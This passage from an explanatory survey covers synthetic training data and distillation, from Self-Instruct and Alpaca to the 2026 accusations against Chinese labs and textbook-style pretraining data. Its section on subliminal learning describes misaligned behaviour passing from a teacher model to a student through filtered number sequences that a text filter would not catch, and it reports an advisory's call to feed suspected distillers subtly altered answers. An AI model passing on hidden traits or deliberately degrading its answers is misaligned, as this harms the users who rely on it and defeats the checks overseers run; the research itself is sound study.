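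Honovich and colleagues also tried plain GPT-3 as the generator. When it wrote only the tasks, the student model's score fell from 48.7 to 44.2. When it also wrote the answers, the score fell to 4.1, mostly because GPT-3 kept writing after it had completed the answer. Wang and colleagues had got usable answers from the same kind of model, probably because they included worked examples in each prompt. It seems that almost any large model could write tasks, but good answers required either careful prompting or a generator already trained to follow instructions.

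### Alpaca and Vicuna

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), released at Stanford in March, combined these lessons. The team reused the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct but had text-davinci-003 write both the tasks and the answers, in a simpler pipeline. This produced 52,000 examples for under $500, less than a cent each. The team then spent under $100 to train the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had just made available to researchers, for three hours on eight rented chips.

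The $600 spent on Alpaca paid for the data and a short final training run. Meta had already paid to pretrain LLaMA, and OpenAI had paid to develop the model that generated the data. LLaMA's licence prohibited commercial use, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its model's output to build competing models, so the team restricted Alpaca to academic research.

The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher 89. With so few comparisons, the win rate could easily be off by 7 percentage points in either direction, and the questions came from the everyday tasks written for Self-Instruct. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For instance, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. Its answers were also typically shorter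 than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were. Other researchers soon tested more strictly whether such models matched their teachers.

The developers of Vicuna, another chatbot built on LLaMA, trained it on about 70,000 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and posted on the website ShareGPT, according to *WizardLM* (2023), a paper from Microsoft and Peking University. The requests came from real users, so the developers didn't have to invent tasks. But ChatGPT had written the replies, so Vicuna inherited its mistakes, as any distilled model does.

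### Evol-Instruct

*WizardLM* argued that both kinds of data were too easy. Few people write difficult requests, and annotators who try to do so all day get tired. The paper used ChatGPT to rate the difficulty of the ShareGPT requests, and most came out as easy or moderate. Its method, Evol-Instruct, makes existing instructions harder in small steps.

WizardLM started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and ran four rounds of rewriting with ChatGPT. In each round, a program picked one of six rewriting prompts at random for each instruction. Five of them make the task harder by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, replacing general terms with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or supplying a complicated input such as a table or code. The sixth asks for a new and rarer task in the same field. A request to sort a list of names might become a request to sort them by surname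 and remove duplicates, and the next round might also forbid built-in sorting functions. Most of the prompts allowed only 10 to 20 extra words, because the researchers feared that a dataset full of extremely hard tasks would make the student model worse at ordinary ones.

ChatGPT also wrote the answers. The program discarded a rewrite if ChatGPT judged it equivalent to the original, if it copied wording from the rewriting prompt, or if the answer had no content. It also discarded any rewrite whose answer was short and contained the word "sorry", which usually meant that ChatGPT couldn't do the task. The process made 624,000 calls to ChatGPT and produced 250,000 instructions, including the originals. By that count, about one rewrite in twenty failed the checks, so they don't seem very strict.

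To compare the data fairly with Vicuna's, the team trained the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 randomly chosen instructions from its set. Ten annotators then ranked answers from several models. The new model's win rate was 12.4 percentage points above Vicuna's on 218 test questions the team had collected, and 3.8 points above it on Vicuna's own 80 questions. The team's test had many more hard questions, the kind Evol-Instruct trains models to answer.

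Human judges preferred the model's answers to those of ChatGPT, its own teacher, in 28.0% of comparisons and preferred ChatGPT's in 40.8%. On the hardest questions, they favored the model by 42.9% to 35.0%. GPT-4, which also graded the answers, rated ChatGPT higher on the hard questions. The researchers suspect that neat formatting swayed the human judges. GPT-4 scored the model at 78% of ChatGPT's level on average, with the clearest gaps in code, mathematics and reasoning.

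### Google's test of AI against human feedback

Anthropic's results left it unclear how well AI judgements could replace human ones, because the preference model had learned from both. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had PaLM 2 Large, one of Google's biggest models at the time, relabel pairs of answers that people had already compared in three public datasets. They trained one preference model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of PaLM 2's smallest version with reinforcement learning. Human raters compared the resulting models with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning.

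| Measure | Baseline | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that raters preferred to the baseline's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies that raters preferred to the baseline's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies to harmful prompts that raters judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Both models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and raters tend to like length. Correcting for length lowered their win rates against the baseline on summaries to 61% with human feedback and 59% with AI feedback, so the two models remained about even.

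The result for harm supports Anthropic's finding. Google's raters marked each reply as harmless or harmful, so a model could dodge a question without penalty, and AI feedback still scored well above human feedback. However, the human labels came from Anthropic's public dataset, so both studies share a weakness if those labels were poor.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. For the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset, that comes to about $5,500 for AI labels and $62,000 for human ones. The AI estimate is based on GPT-4's prices at the time and covers reading each pair twice and writing a short rationale each time. The human estimate is based on Google Cloud's annotation rates and leaves out the cost of training the annotators.

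The judge had to read each pair twice because it tended to favor whichever answer stood in a certain position. When the researchers swapped the two answers, PaLM 2 Large still chose the same position in 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 did so in 56%. Averaging the two readings cancels much of this bias, but the small model still agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of summaries, compared with 78.0% for the large one. People agree with each other on 73% to 77% of such pairs. The large model probably looks better in that comparison than it should, because its score counts only pairs on which the human annotators were confident.

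A small labeller was still useful. When the smallest PaLM 2 labelled data for a student of its own size, raters preferred the student's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large model did the labelling. Adding AI labels to human labels was no better than using human labels alone.

### What the data lacked

Of the groups that generated their examples with a fresh pipeline, only two published an estimate of how many were correct.

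| Dataset | Human seed | Writer of the answers | Examples | Cost of the data | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, by Wang and colleagues | 175 tasks | GPT-3 | 82,439 | about $600 | 54% |
| Unnatural Instructions, by Honovich and colleagues | 15 examples | text-davinci-002 | 240,670 | about $2,400 | 56.5% |
| Alpaca, by Taori and colleagues | 175 tasks | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 | under $500 | not given |
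| Evol-Instruct, in *WizardLM* | Alpaca's 52,000 tasks | ChatGPT | 250,000 | 624,000 ChatGPT calls | not given |

The filters these groups describe checked for duplicates, empty replies and signs that the generator had misunderstood the prompt. None tested whether an answer was correct, although a program could have counted the vowels in "hello", run the generated code or compared a sum with a known result. This hardly mattered while the aim was to teach a model to respond in the right format, but it mattered much more for mathematics and code, where a correctly formatted reply can still be wrong.

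Diversity is harder to judge. The synthetic sets were more varied than the academic collections of the time. Honovich and colleagues found 117 kinds of task in a sample of 200, and the inputs were less similar to each other than those in the human-made collection that had supplied their 15 examples. But a filter based on shared words only removes near-copies, so a generator can still return to the same subjects. Wang and colleagues therefore expected their gains to lean toward common kinds of task, which GPT-3 knew best. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes one remedy, in which the generator writes instructions for each topic in a list of distinct topics.

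Another remedy was to train models to produce human-written text, as in back-translation. In the Meta paper *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues treated web pages as answers and had a model write an instruction that each page might answer. The model then picked out the best pairs, and the researchers trained a stronger model on them and repeated the process. After two rounds, the resulting model beat every other LLaMA-based model on a public leaderboard except those trained on a stronger model's output.

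The groups also tested their student models weakly. The test sets ranged from 80 to 252 questions, and the graders were often the authors or GPT-4, so small differences between these models, such as the one-win gap between Alpaca and its teacher, don't mean much.

### Which steps survive

Developers still use most of the individual steps. Lambert's account of current practice, *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, describes models writing new prompts from seed examples, as in Self-Instruct, and modifying existing prompts, as in Evol-Instruct. Strong models write the answers, as they did for Alpaca, and judge pairs of answers, as in Constitutional AI. The Alpaca data is now used mainly in beginners' guides, because a model trains on it quickly.

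Developers have changed quality control much more. They now filter answers as well as prompts, often with a model as the grader, and for mathematics and code they can check the result directly. They have also largely stopped using plain pretrained models to write answers.

AI judges now do more than label pairs. Lambert notes that developers adapted the same tools to evaluate finished models, and later to score answers against written criteria during reinforcement learning on tasks with no checkable answer. Lee and colleagues tried an early form of this scoring in Google's 2023 study. They had a model rate each summary from 1 to 10 and used the rating directly as the reward, without training a preference model. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same small judge had labelled pairs for a preference model.

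Alpaca and Vicuna were trained to copy finished answers, so their training didn't include recovering from their own mistakes. One badly chosen word can lead such a model into text unlike its training data, where further errors become more likely. In on-policy distillation, a newer alternative, the student model writes the answer itself, and training moves its probabilities for each next word toward the teacher's. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with newer forms of distillation like this. Like Hinton's original method, on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, so a small group generally can't use it with a closed model that provides only finished answers, but it can use an open model as the teacher.

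## The view that cheap synthetic data is borrowed capability

Alpaca's $600 bill did not include the cost of developing the two models it relied on. Some critics consider such omitted costs the most important fact about synthetic data. They argue that the data is cheap because another developer has already paid for the teacher model, and that a student that learns by imitation can get closer to its teacher but never overtake it. Just Security, a website on national security law, makes this argument about Chinese laboratories, accusing them of taking advanced capabilities "without bearing the compute, engineering, and safety costs" behind them.

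The cost figures cited in support of this view are hard to compare. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, a legal commentary, compares the more than $2 billion that GPT-5 reportedly cost to develop with roughly $6 million for DeepSeek's R1. Some of the gap exists because the first figure covers a whole development effort and the second covers only the extra computing for training.

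Teacher models are clearly expensive. It is less obvious that a student model can gain only so much by imitating one, and a group at Berkeley tested this two months after Alpaca came out.

### What imitation copied in 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on answers from ChatGPT. They paid nothing for the answers, because people had already posted them online. About 50,000 conversations came from ShareGPT, the site that Vicuna's developers used. A research collection comparing ChatGPT with human experts supplied 27,000 answers, and public chat servers with ChatGPT bots supplied 10,000. They varied the training data from 300,000 to 150 million tokens.

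The student models looked very good at first. In a blind comparison with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, about 70 crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends.

Automatic tests gave different results. The researchers used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects; HumanEval, a set of programming problems; and Natural Questions, which asks for short facts. Training on the conversations improved none of the scores and lowered some, however much data the students had. Scores rose steadily with the size of the pretrained model. On Natural Questions, the researchers also tested a second kind of student, trained on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote for the purpose.

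| Training data | 7-billion student | 13-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain LLaMA) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written factual questions | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT's own score | 31 | 31 |

Narrow imitation therefore worked where broad imitation failed. The 13-billion-parameter student closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT on this one task. It can't have learned most of the tested facts from 6,000 questions, so much of the gain probably came from practice at giving short answers from knowledge it already had. This fits the researchers' own account that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA, and the conversations were perhaps a thousandth the size of a pretraining set.

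The crowdworkers were impressed because the students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, a student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the student's.

In one example, the researchers asked how actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method, improves on an older one called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the student model both gave an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but every point in the student's was wrong. For instance, it said REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic at all. A rater who doesn't know the subject has little to judge by except the format. The researchers had also removed programming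 questions from the human test because crowdworkers couldn't check the answers reliably, so the raters never saw one of the students' weak areas.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a small group would do better to improve its pretrained model than to collect more imitation data. They also concluded that a company that leads because of its pretraining is fairly safe from imitators, but that a company that has only added private fine-tuning data to a public model is vulnerable, because a rival with an equally good base model can copy its model's behaviour cheaply.

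"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested only direct imitation of finished answers, with student models of up to 13 billion parameters. It suggested that using the teacher as a judge, or choosing the questions more cleverly, might work better. It also allowed that broad imitation might be possible, but only with a far larger and more varied dataset, closer to the scale of pretraining.

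### Copying the steps as well as the answer

Microsoft tried something like that larger dataset within weeks, with *Orca* (2023). Its developers thought earlier student models had learned so little because they saw answers without the reasoning. They took requests from a large existing research collection and added instructions telling the teacher model, for example, to think step by step and justify its answer. They gathered about 5 million explained answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, and trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the first set and then on the second.

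| Test | Vicuna (13 billion) | Orca | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning puzzles | 23.3 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 67.4 |
| AGIEval, questions from admission and professional exams | 29.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 62.0 |

Orca started from the same family of models as Vicuna but scored more than twice as high on the puzzles, matching one of its two teachers. Gudibande and colleagues' result therefore doesn't set a limit on what a 13-billion-parameter model can learn by imitation. They were right that such learning takes a lot of data, since Orca needed roughly 70 times as many examples as they had used. Orca's training data differed from Vicuna's in both amount and kind, so comparing the two models doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. On both tests, Orca remained far behind GPT-4, the stronger teacher.

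Later student models needed much less data. For *s1* (2025), researchers at Stanford and elsewhere selected 1,000 difficult questions, had a Google reasoning model write out its working on each, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results. Its score rose from 27% to 50% on a 30-problem mathematics competition, and from 49% to about 57% on PhD-level science questions, which call for more knowledge. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected was hardly any better than training on the 1,000.

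That pattern supports the Berkeley group's account of fine-tuning more than it contradicts it. A thousand examples contain very little mathematics, so the Qwen model must have had most of what it needed from its own training and learned mainly to work at length before answering. The student borrowed that habit, which was cheap to copy, but the larger and costlier part, the base model, came from Alibaba.

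In this kind of training, the teacher also roughly limits how capable the student can become, because a student that only reproduces the teacher's answers has no source of better ones. Developers can get past this limit by checking answers independently or using several teachers.

### What else the student inherits

Students that imitate a teacher model pick up its habits as well as its skills. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models wrote fewer toxic sentences the more ChatGPT data they were trained on, because they picked up its habit of declining questionable requests, which OpenAI had also paid to develop. Students also inherit the teacher's biases and weaknesses, and no amount of imitation data corrects those. Training a student on facts it doesn't know may even do harm, because it learns to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer.

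Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion about safety. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models built by copying its own without permission are unlikely to keep the safeguards. Both conclusions can be true, because a student model copies what is in its training data. The Berkeley student models learned from ordinary conversations, some of which included refusals. A dataset of programming tasks would contain almost no refusals. A developer can also ask the teacher model for behaviour that its owner would not choose. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents, in forms that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from such subjects.

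*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student model can inherit a trait that its training text never mentions. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, filtered the output and trained a student on it. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. When they trained a teacher to behave badly, its numbers made the student behave badly too. A filter that looks for the trait in the text would not catch this.

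The transfer largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and a little algebra suggests why. Suppose both start from the same parameters, and the teacher's have since shifted by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce that difference moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this is toward the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

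Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's shift, whatever the input is about. The argument doesn't guarantee this if the two models started from different parameters.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Earlier experiments had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and had also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models, though a student inherits the trait only some of the time. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the 2026 paper concentrates on open models, and the LoRA explanation is harder to apply to the strongest original results.

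This route should matter little for a lab that copies a rival's closed model, because the two models almost never share a base. It matters more for a company that generates data with its own previous model, or for a small group that uses one version of an open model to teach another.

### Whose permission the student needs

Companies that sell access to strong models restrict how customers may use the output. According to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms limit the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's bar customers from training competing systems without permission. These restrictions are contractual; distillation itself is not illegal, and developers in many countries do it.

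Developers also distil models openly. Lambert says builders of open models commonly distil training data from closed commercial ones. Closed companies distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body founded by the largest American developers, therefore separates authorised distillation from the adversarial kind. Both use the same technique, but in authorised distillation the teacher model's owner has agreed to it.

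Courts may have to decide whether the law protects more than the contract does. The Mondaq commentary explains that under American law, a trade secret must have economic value because it isn't generally known, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's parameters easily fit that description, but its answers are a harder fit because the company sells them to anyone who pays, even if a million answers together reveal something that no single one does.

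### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. It attributes each campaign to a company using technical records such as network addresses and payment details, and in some cases information from other companies that saw the same activity.

| Published | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
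| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

The June figure comes from a letter to two US senators and covers April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports that the September figure is part of a total of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns.

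Exchanges vary in length, and a long programming session could yield many times more than 2,000 tokens of output. If each exchange yielded 2,000, DeepSeek's share would be 300 million tokens, less than the open Tülu 3 collection. MiniMax's would be 26 billion, more than twice OpenThoughts 3, and Alibaba's would be about 300 billion, or about 2% of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. Alibaba's share would also be some 2,000 times what Gudibande and colleagues had, which begins to approach the scale they thought broad imitation would need. DeepSeek's share would not, and the company that did most to make people think of Chinese models as cheap accounts for less than 1% of Anthropic's February total. That total covers only Claude, and only the activity that Anthropic detected.

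All three campaigns in the February report concentrated on Claude's strongest abilities, such as writing code and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria to train its own model by reinforcement learning, one of the methods that Gudibande and colleagues had not tested. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This detail fits the borrowed-capability view best, because a company that works this way has to wait for someone else's next model.

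On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse them of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also recommend that American companies defend themselves by subtly altering their answers to suspected distillers, whose models would then inherit the errors.

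The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of data taken from American models. DeepSeek had presented the figure as the cost of the final training run only, excluding earlier research. But the agencies are right that when a model learns from another model's outputs, its training cost leaves out the cost of training the other model.

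Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, ties it to R1 and V3, and puts R1's release in early 2025. Yet its list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025 and so could have contributed only to later versions, if at all. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the general charge, but they are a reason for caution in treating the lists as a precise record of which models were used to train which.

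### Chips and the Reuters review

In November 2026 Reuters published an investigation, also carried by AsiaOne, that reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It traces how distillation moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use and links it to American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was that the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly. An American model answers a difficult question once, and the Chinese team can train on the saved answer as often as it likes.

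These projects are small compared with Anthropic's counts, and the researchers published them openly. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A 2026 project by Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, and trained a smaller model to do the dividing. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into manufacturing, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

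Training on a stronger model's answers saves compute but doesn't remove the need for it. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so export limits restrict it as well as direct training. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. A delay that long would be unlikely if copied answers could replace chips.

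### The replies

After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling leading US models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said that distillation is widespread in both countries. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's development, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*. In private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told American officials that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitment.

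Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment from Reuters or the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The Global Times article on Anthropic's letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He describes distillation as a common way to compress models and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder", a phrase for denying latecomers the methods one used to get ahead.

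This charge has some force because the teacher models also depend on other people's work. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's February accusations beside the $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, that the company agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors. They had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. If a student's low cost is borrowed because someone else paid for the teacher, the teacher's cost is partly borrowed from the people who wrote its training text. But the settlement doesn't make the distillation permissible or show how much of the students' ability came from it.

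Opinions differ sharply on how much Chinese models owe to distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published research doesn't fully support either side. In 2023, imitation alone did little for a student with a weak base model, but by 2025 a thousand examples were enough for a large gain in mathematics when the base model was strong. A developer that gains much from a teacher has therefore usually done a good deal of pretraining first, or started from the work of someone who did.

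Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained a model on o1's answers cautioned that relying too heavily on this method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by the companies whose models they copy.

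## The view that synthetic text is better training material

The dispute over distillation is about where a cheap student model's ability comes from. Other researchers think synthetic data is valuable regardless of who paid for the teacher model. In their view, web text is poor training material, and a model learns more per token from text written for learning, whether its developer is rich or poor.

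A model pretrained on web text has to predict every kind of page people write. The BeyondWeb paper, *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, lists personal blogs, product pages and news articles as the most common kinds. Its researchers had GPT-4o label 10,000 random samples from the RedPajama web dataset, and only about 2.7% were conversational, although conversation is a main use of finished models. Poor pages may also do harm beyond wasting compute. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company Pleias, cites experiments in which models that read seven parts junk to one part useful text could store only a twentieth as much useful knowledge.

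Researchers make better text in two ways. In textbook-style generation, a model writes new text from a topic or a short prompt. In rephrasing, it rewrites an existing page in a more useful form while keeping its content.

### Writing lessons from scratch

*TinyStories* (2023) tried textbook-style generation on very small models. Models of about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, rarely write more than a few coherent words, even after long training. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that three- or four-year-olds usually know, and trained new models on them. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters then wrote fluent, varied stories several paragraphs long, with almost perfect grammar. GPT-4 graded these models' stories as a teacher would grade a pupil's work.

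The stories left out most of the vocabulary and facts that a web-trained model has to learn, so a tiny model had enough capacity for grammar and plot. Teaching a model anything outside a small child's world would require generating text about that too.

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, did this for programming at Microsoft. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a later paper on code models, describes how they chose their web data. The recipe for their model, phi-1, had four steps:

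1. Use GPT-4 to train a classifier that recognises code of high educational value, and keep only the web data that it rates highly. This gave 6 billion tokens.
2. Have GPT-3.5 write textbooks and exercises, which added 1 billion tokens.
3. Train a model of 1.3 billion parameters on the result. This took four days on eight chips.
4. Train the model further on a set of coding exercises.

The next table shows the share of problems each model solved at the first attempt on HumanEval and MBPP, a second set of entry-level Python tasks. The figures come from a comparison reprinted in *Dr. Boot*.

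| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 1.1 billion | 236 billion | 14.0% | 35.0% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1 billion | 577 billion | 29.3% | 35.3% |
| PaLM-Coder | 540 billion | 780 billion | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | not given | 47% | – |
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 50.6% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 | not given | not given | 67% | – |

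Phi-1 was trained on less than a hundredth as many tokens as PaLM-Coder but scored well above it on both tests. It also slightly outscored GPT-3.5, which had written phi-1's exercises. A version with 350 million parameters reached 45% on HumanEval. But six-sevenths of the training text was filtered web data, so the result is as much evidence for careful selection as for synthetic text. Tramel's lecture counts all 7 billion tokens as synthetic, which overstates the evidence for synthetic text.

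The next model, phi-1.5, allowed a cleaner comparison. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) compares two models of 1.3 billion parameters, one trained only on filtered web text and the other mostly on synthetic textbooks, with no web pages. The web model solved 17.2% of HumanEval and the textbook model solved 34.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the web model scored under 3%, while the textbook model scored 40.2% by writing short programs to work out the answers. A third model, trained on both kinds of text, was clearly better than the textbook model at reasoning.

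### Did phi learn the tests?

A model that generates training data can also pass on test questions to the model trained on it. Researchers call this benchmark contamination, and it makes a score measure memory instead of skill. Phi was unusually exposed to it. HumanEval had been public since 2021, so GPT-3.5 may have learned from it and written close variants when asked for exercises. The last step of phi-1's training also used short exercises like those in HumanEval. Microsoft did not publish the training data, so outsiders can't search it for copied questions.

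Scores on the second test, MBPP, give a rough check. If only HumanEval had leaked, phi-1's lead over other models should be much larger there than on MBPP. Its lead over SantaCoder is 37 points on HumanEval and 21 on MBPP, which fits a leak. But its lead over CodeGen-Mono is nearly the same on both tests (21 and 20), and its lead over CodeGeeX, another code model in the same comparison, is slightly larger on MBPP (28 and 31). The pattern is too mixed to support the charge of a leak, but it doesn't rule one out, because MBPP is also public and its tasks are similar.

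A later audit shows that test contamination is hard to settle even with open data. Niklaus and colleagues, the Hugging Face team that made FinePhrase, searched 5 billion tokens of each of their datasets for runs of ten consecutive words or tokens that also occur in a test. Their rewritten pages had 735 matching documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the original pages. This rules out wholesale copying, but the search would miss test questions that had been reworded.

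Even if no test questions leak into the training data, training on text written as exercises and answers can raise test scores faster than it improves general ability. This caveat applies to every result below.

### Why web text came back

Cosmopedia (2024) was Hugging Face's open attempt to repeat the phi recipe. Mixtral, an open model, wrote about 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, totaling about 25 billion tokens, from prompts based on web samples and a list of topics. Cosmopedia helped when added to weak web text. In DatologyAI's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.6% when trained on RedPajama alone and 58.6% when Cosmopedia made up 40% of its training tokens.

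Cosmopedia did much worse than well-filtered web text in tests by Niklaus and colleagues, scoring 10.33 on a test suite where the web dataset DCLM scored 13.77. The gap was widest on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, where Cosmopedia scored 2.34 and DCLM 13.76. A generator prompted with a list of topics leaves out most of the odd facts that people post online.

DatologyAI also tested whether the textbook writing itself helped. It had an 8-billion-parameter model summarise web pages with a two-line prompt and trained a small student on equal parts web text and summaries. The student scored 46.7%, compared with 47.1% for one given Cosmopedia and 45.5% for one trained on the same web text twice. Much of Cosmopedia's benefit may therefore come from packing more information into each token, which a summary does with far less compute.

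Microsoft's later phi models mixed in web text. According to Tramel, phi-2 was trained on about 250 billion tokens of mixed text, and about 40% of the training text was synthetic for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o on tests of science and mathematics. He has no inside knowledge of why Microsoft added web text, but suggests two reasons. Nobody can list everything a model should know, so the method runs out of topics long before it reaches trillions of tokens. The synthetic text is also narrower than the web, so models miss abilities that users take for granted. He adds that in experiments by Kang and colleagues, textbook-style text did harm when it made up a large share of the mixture, but rephrased text did not.

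The method is still used on a smaller scale. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that synthetic textbooks work better in mid-training when the generator organises them as whole books.

### Rewriting what is already there

Rephrasing leaves the web to supply the knowledge. The generator only changes how the page presents it, which a small model can do:

1. Choose source pages, usually with a classifier that scores them for quality.
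2. Give each page to the generator with a prompt that asks for a particular format, such as questions and answers.
3. Repeat with other formats, so that one page yields several different texts.
4. Mix the rewrites with ordinary web text and train the student on both.

Take an invented paragraph from a bakery's website:

> We moved to Mill Street in 2009 and now open at six. On a normal Saturday we sell 240 loaves, a third of them rye. Whatever is left at closing goes to the shelter next door.

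A prompt for a mathematical word problem might produce this:

> A bakery sells 240 loaves on a Saturday, and one third of them are rye. How many are not rye? Solution: 240 ÷ 3 = 80 loaves are rye. 240 − 80 = 160 loaves are not.

A prompt for a list of frequently asked questions might produce this:

> When did the bakery move to Mill Street? It moved in 2009. What happens to unsold bread? The bakery gives it to the shelter next door.

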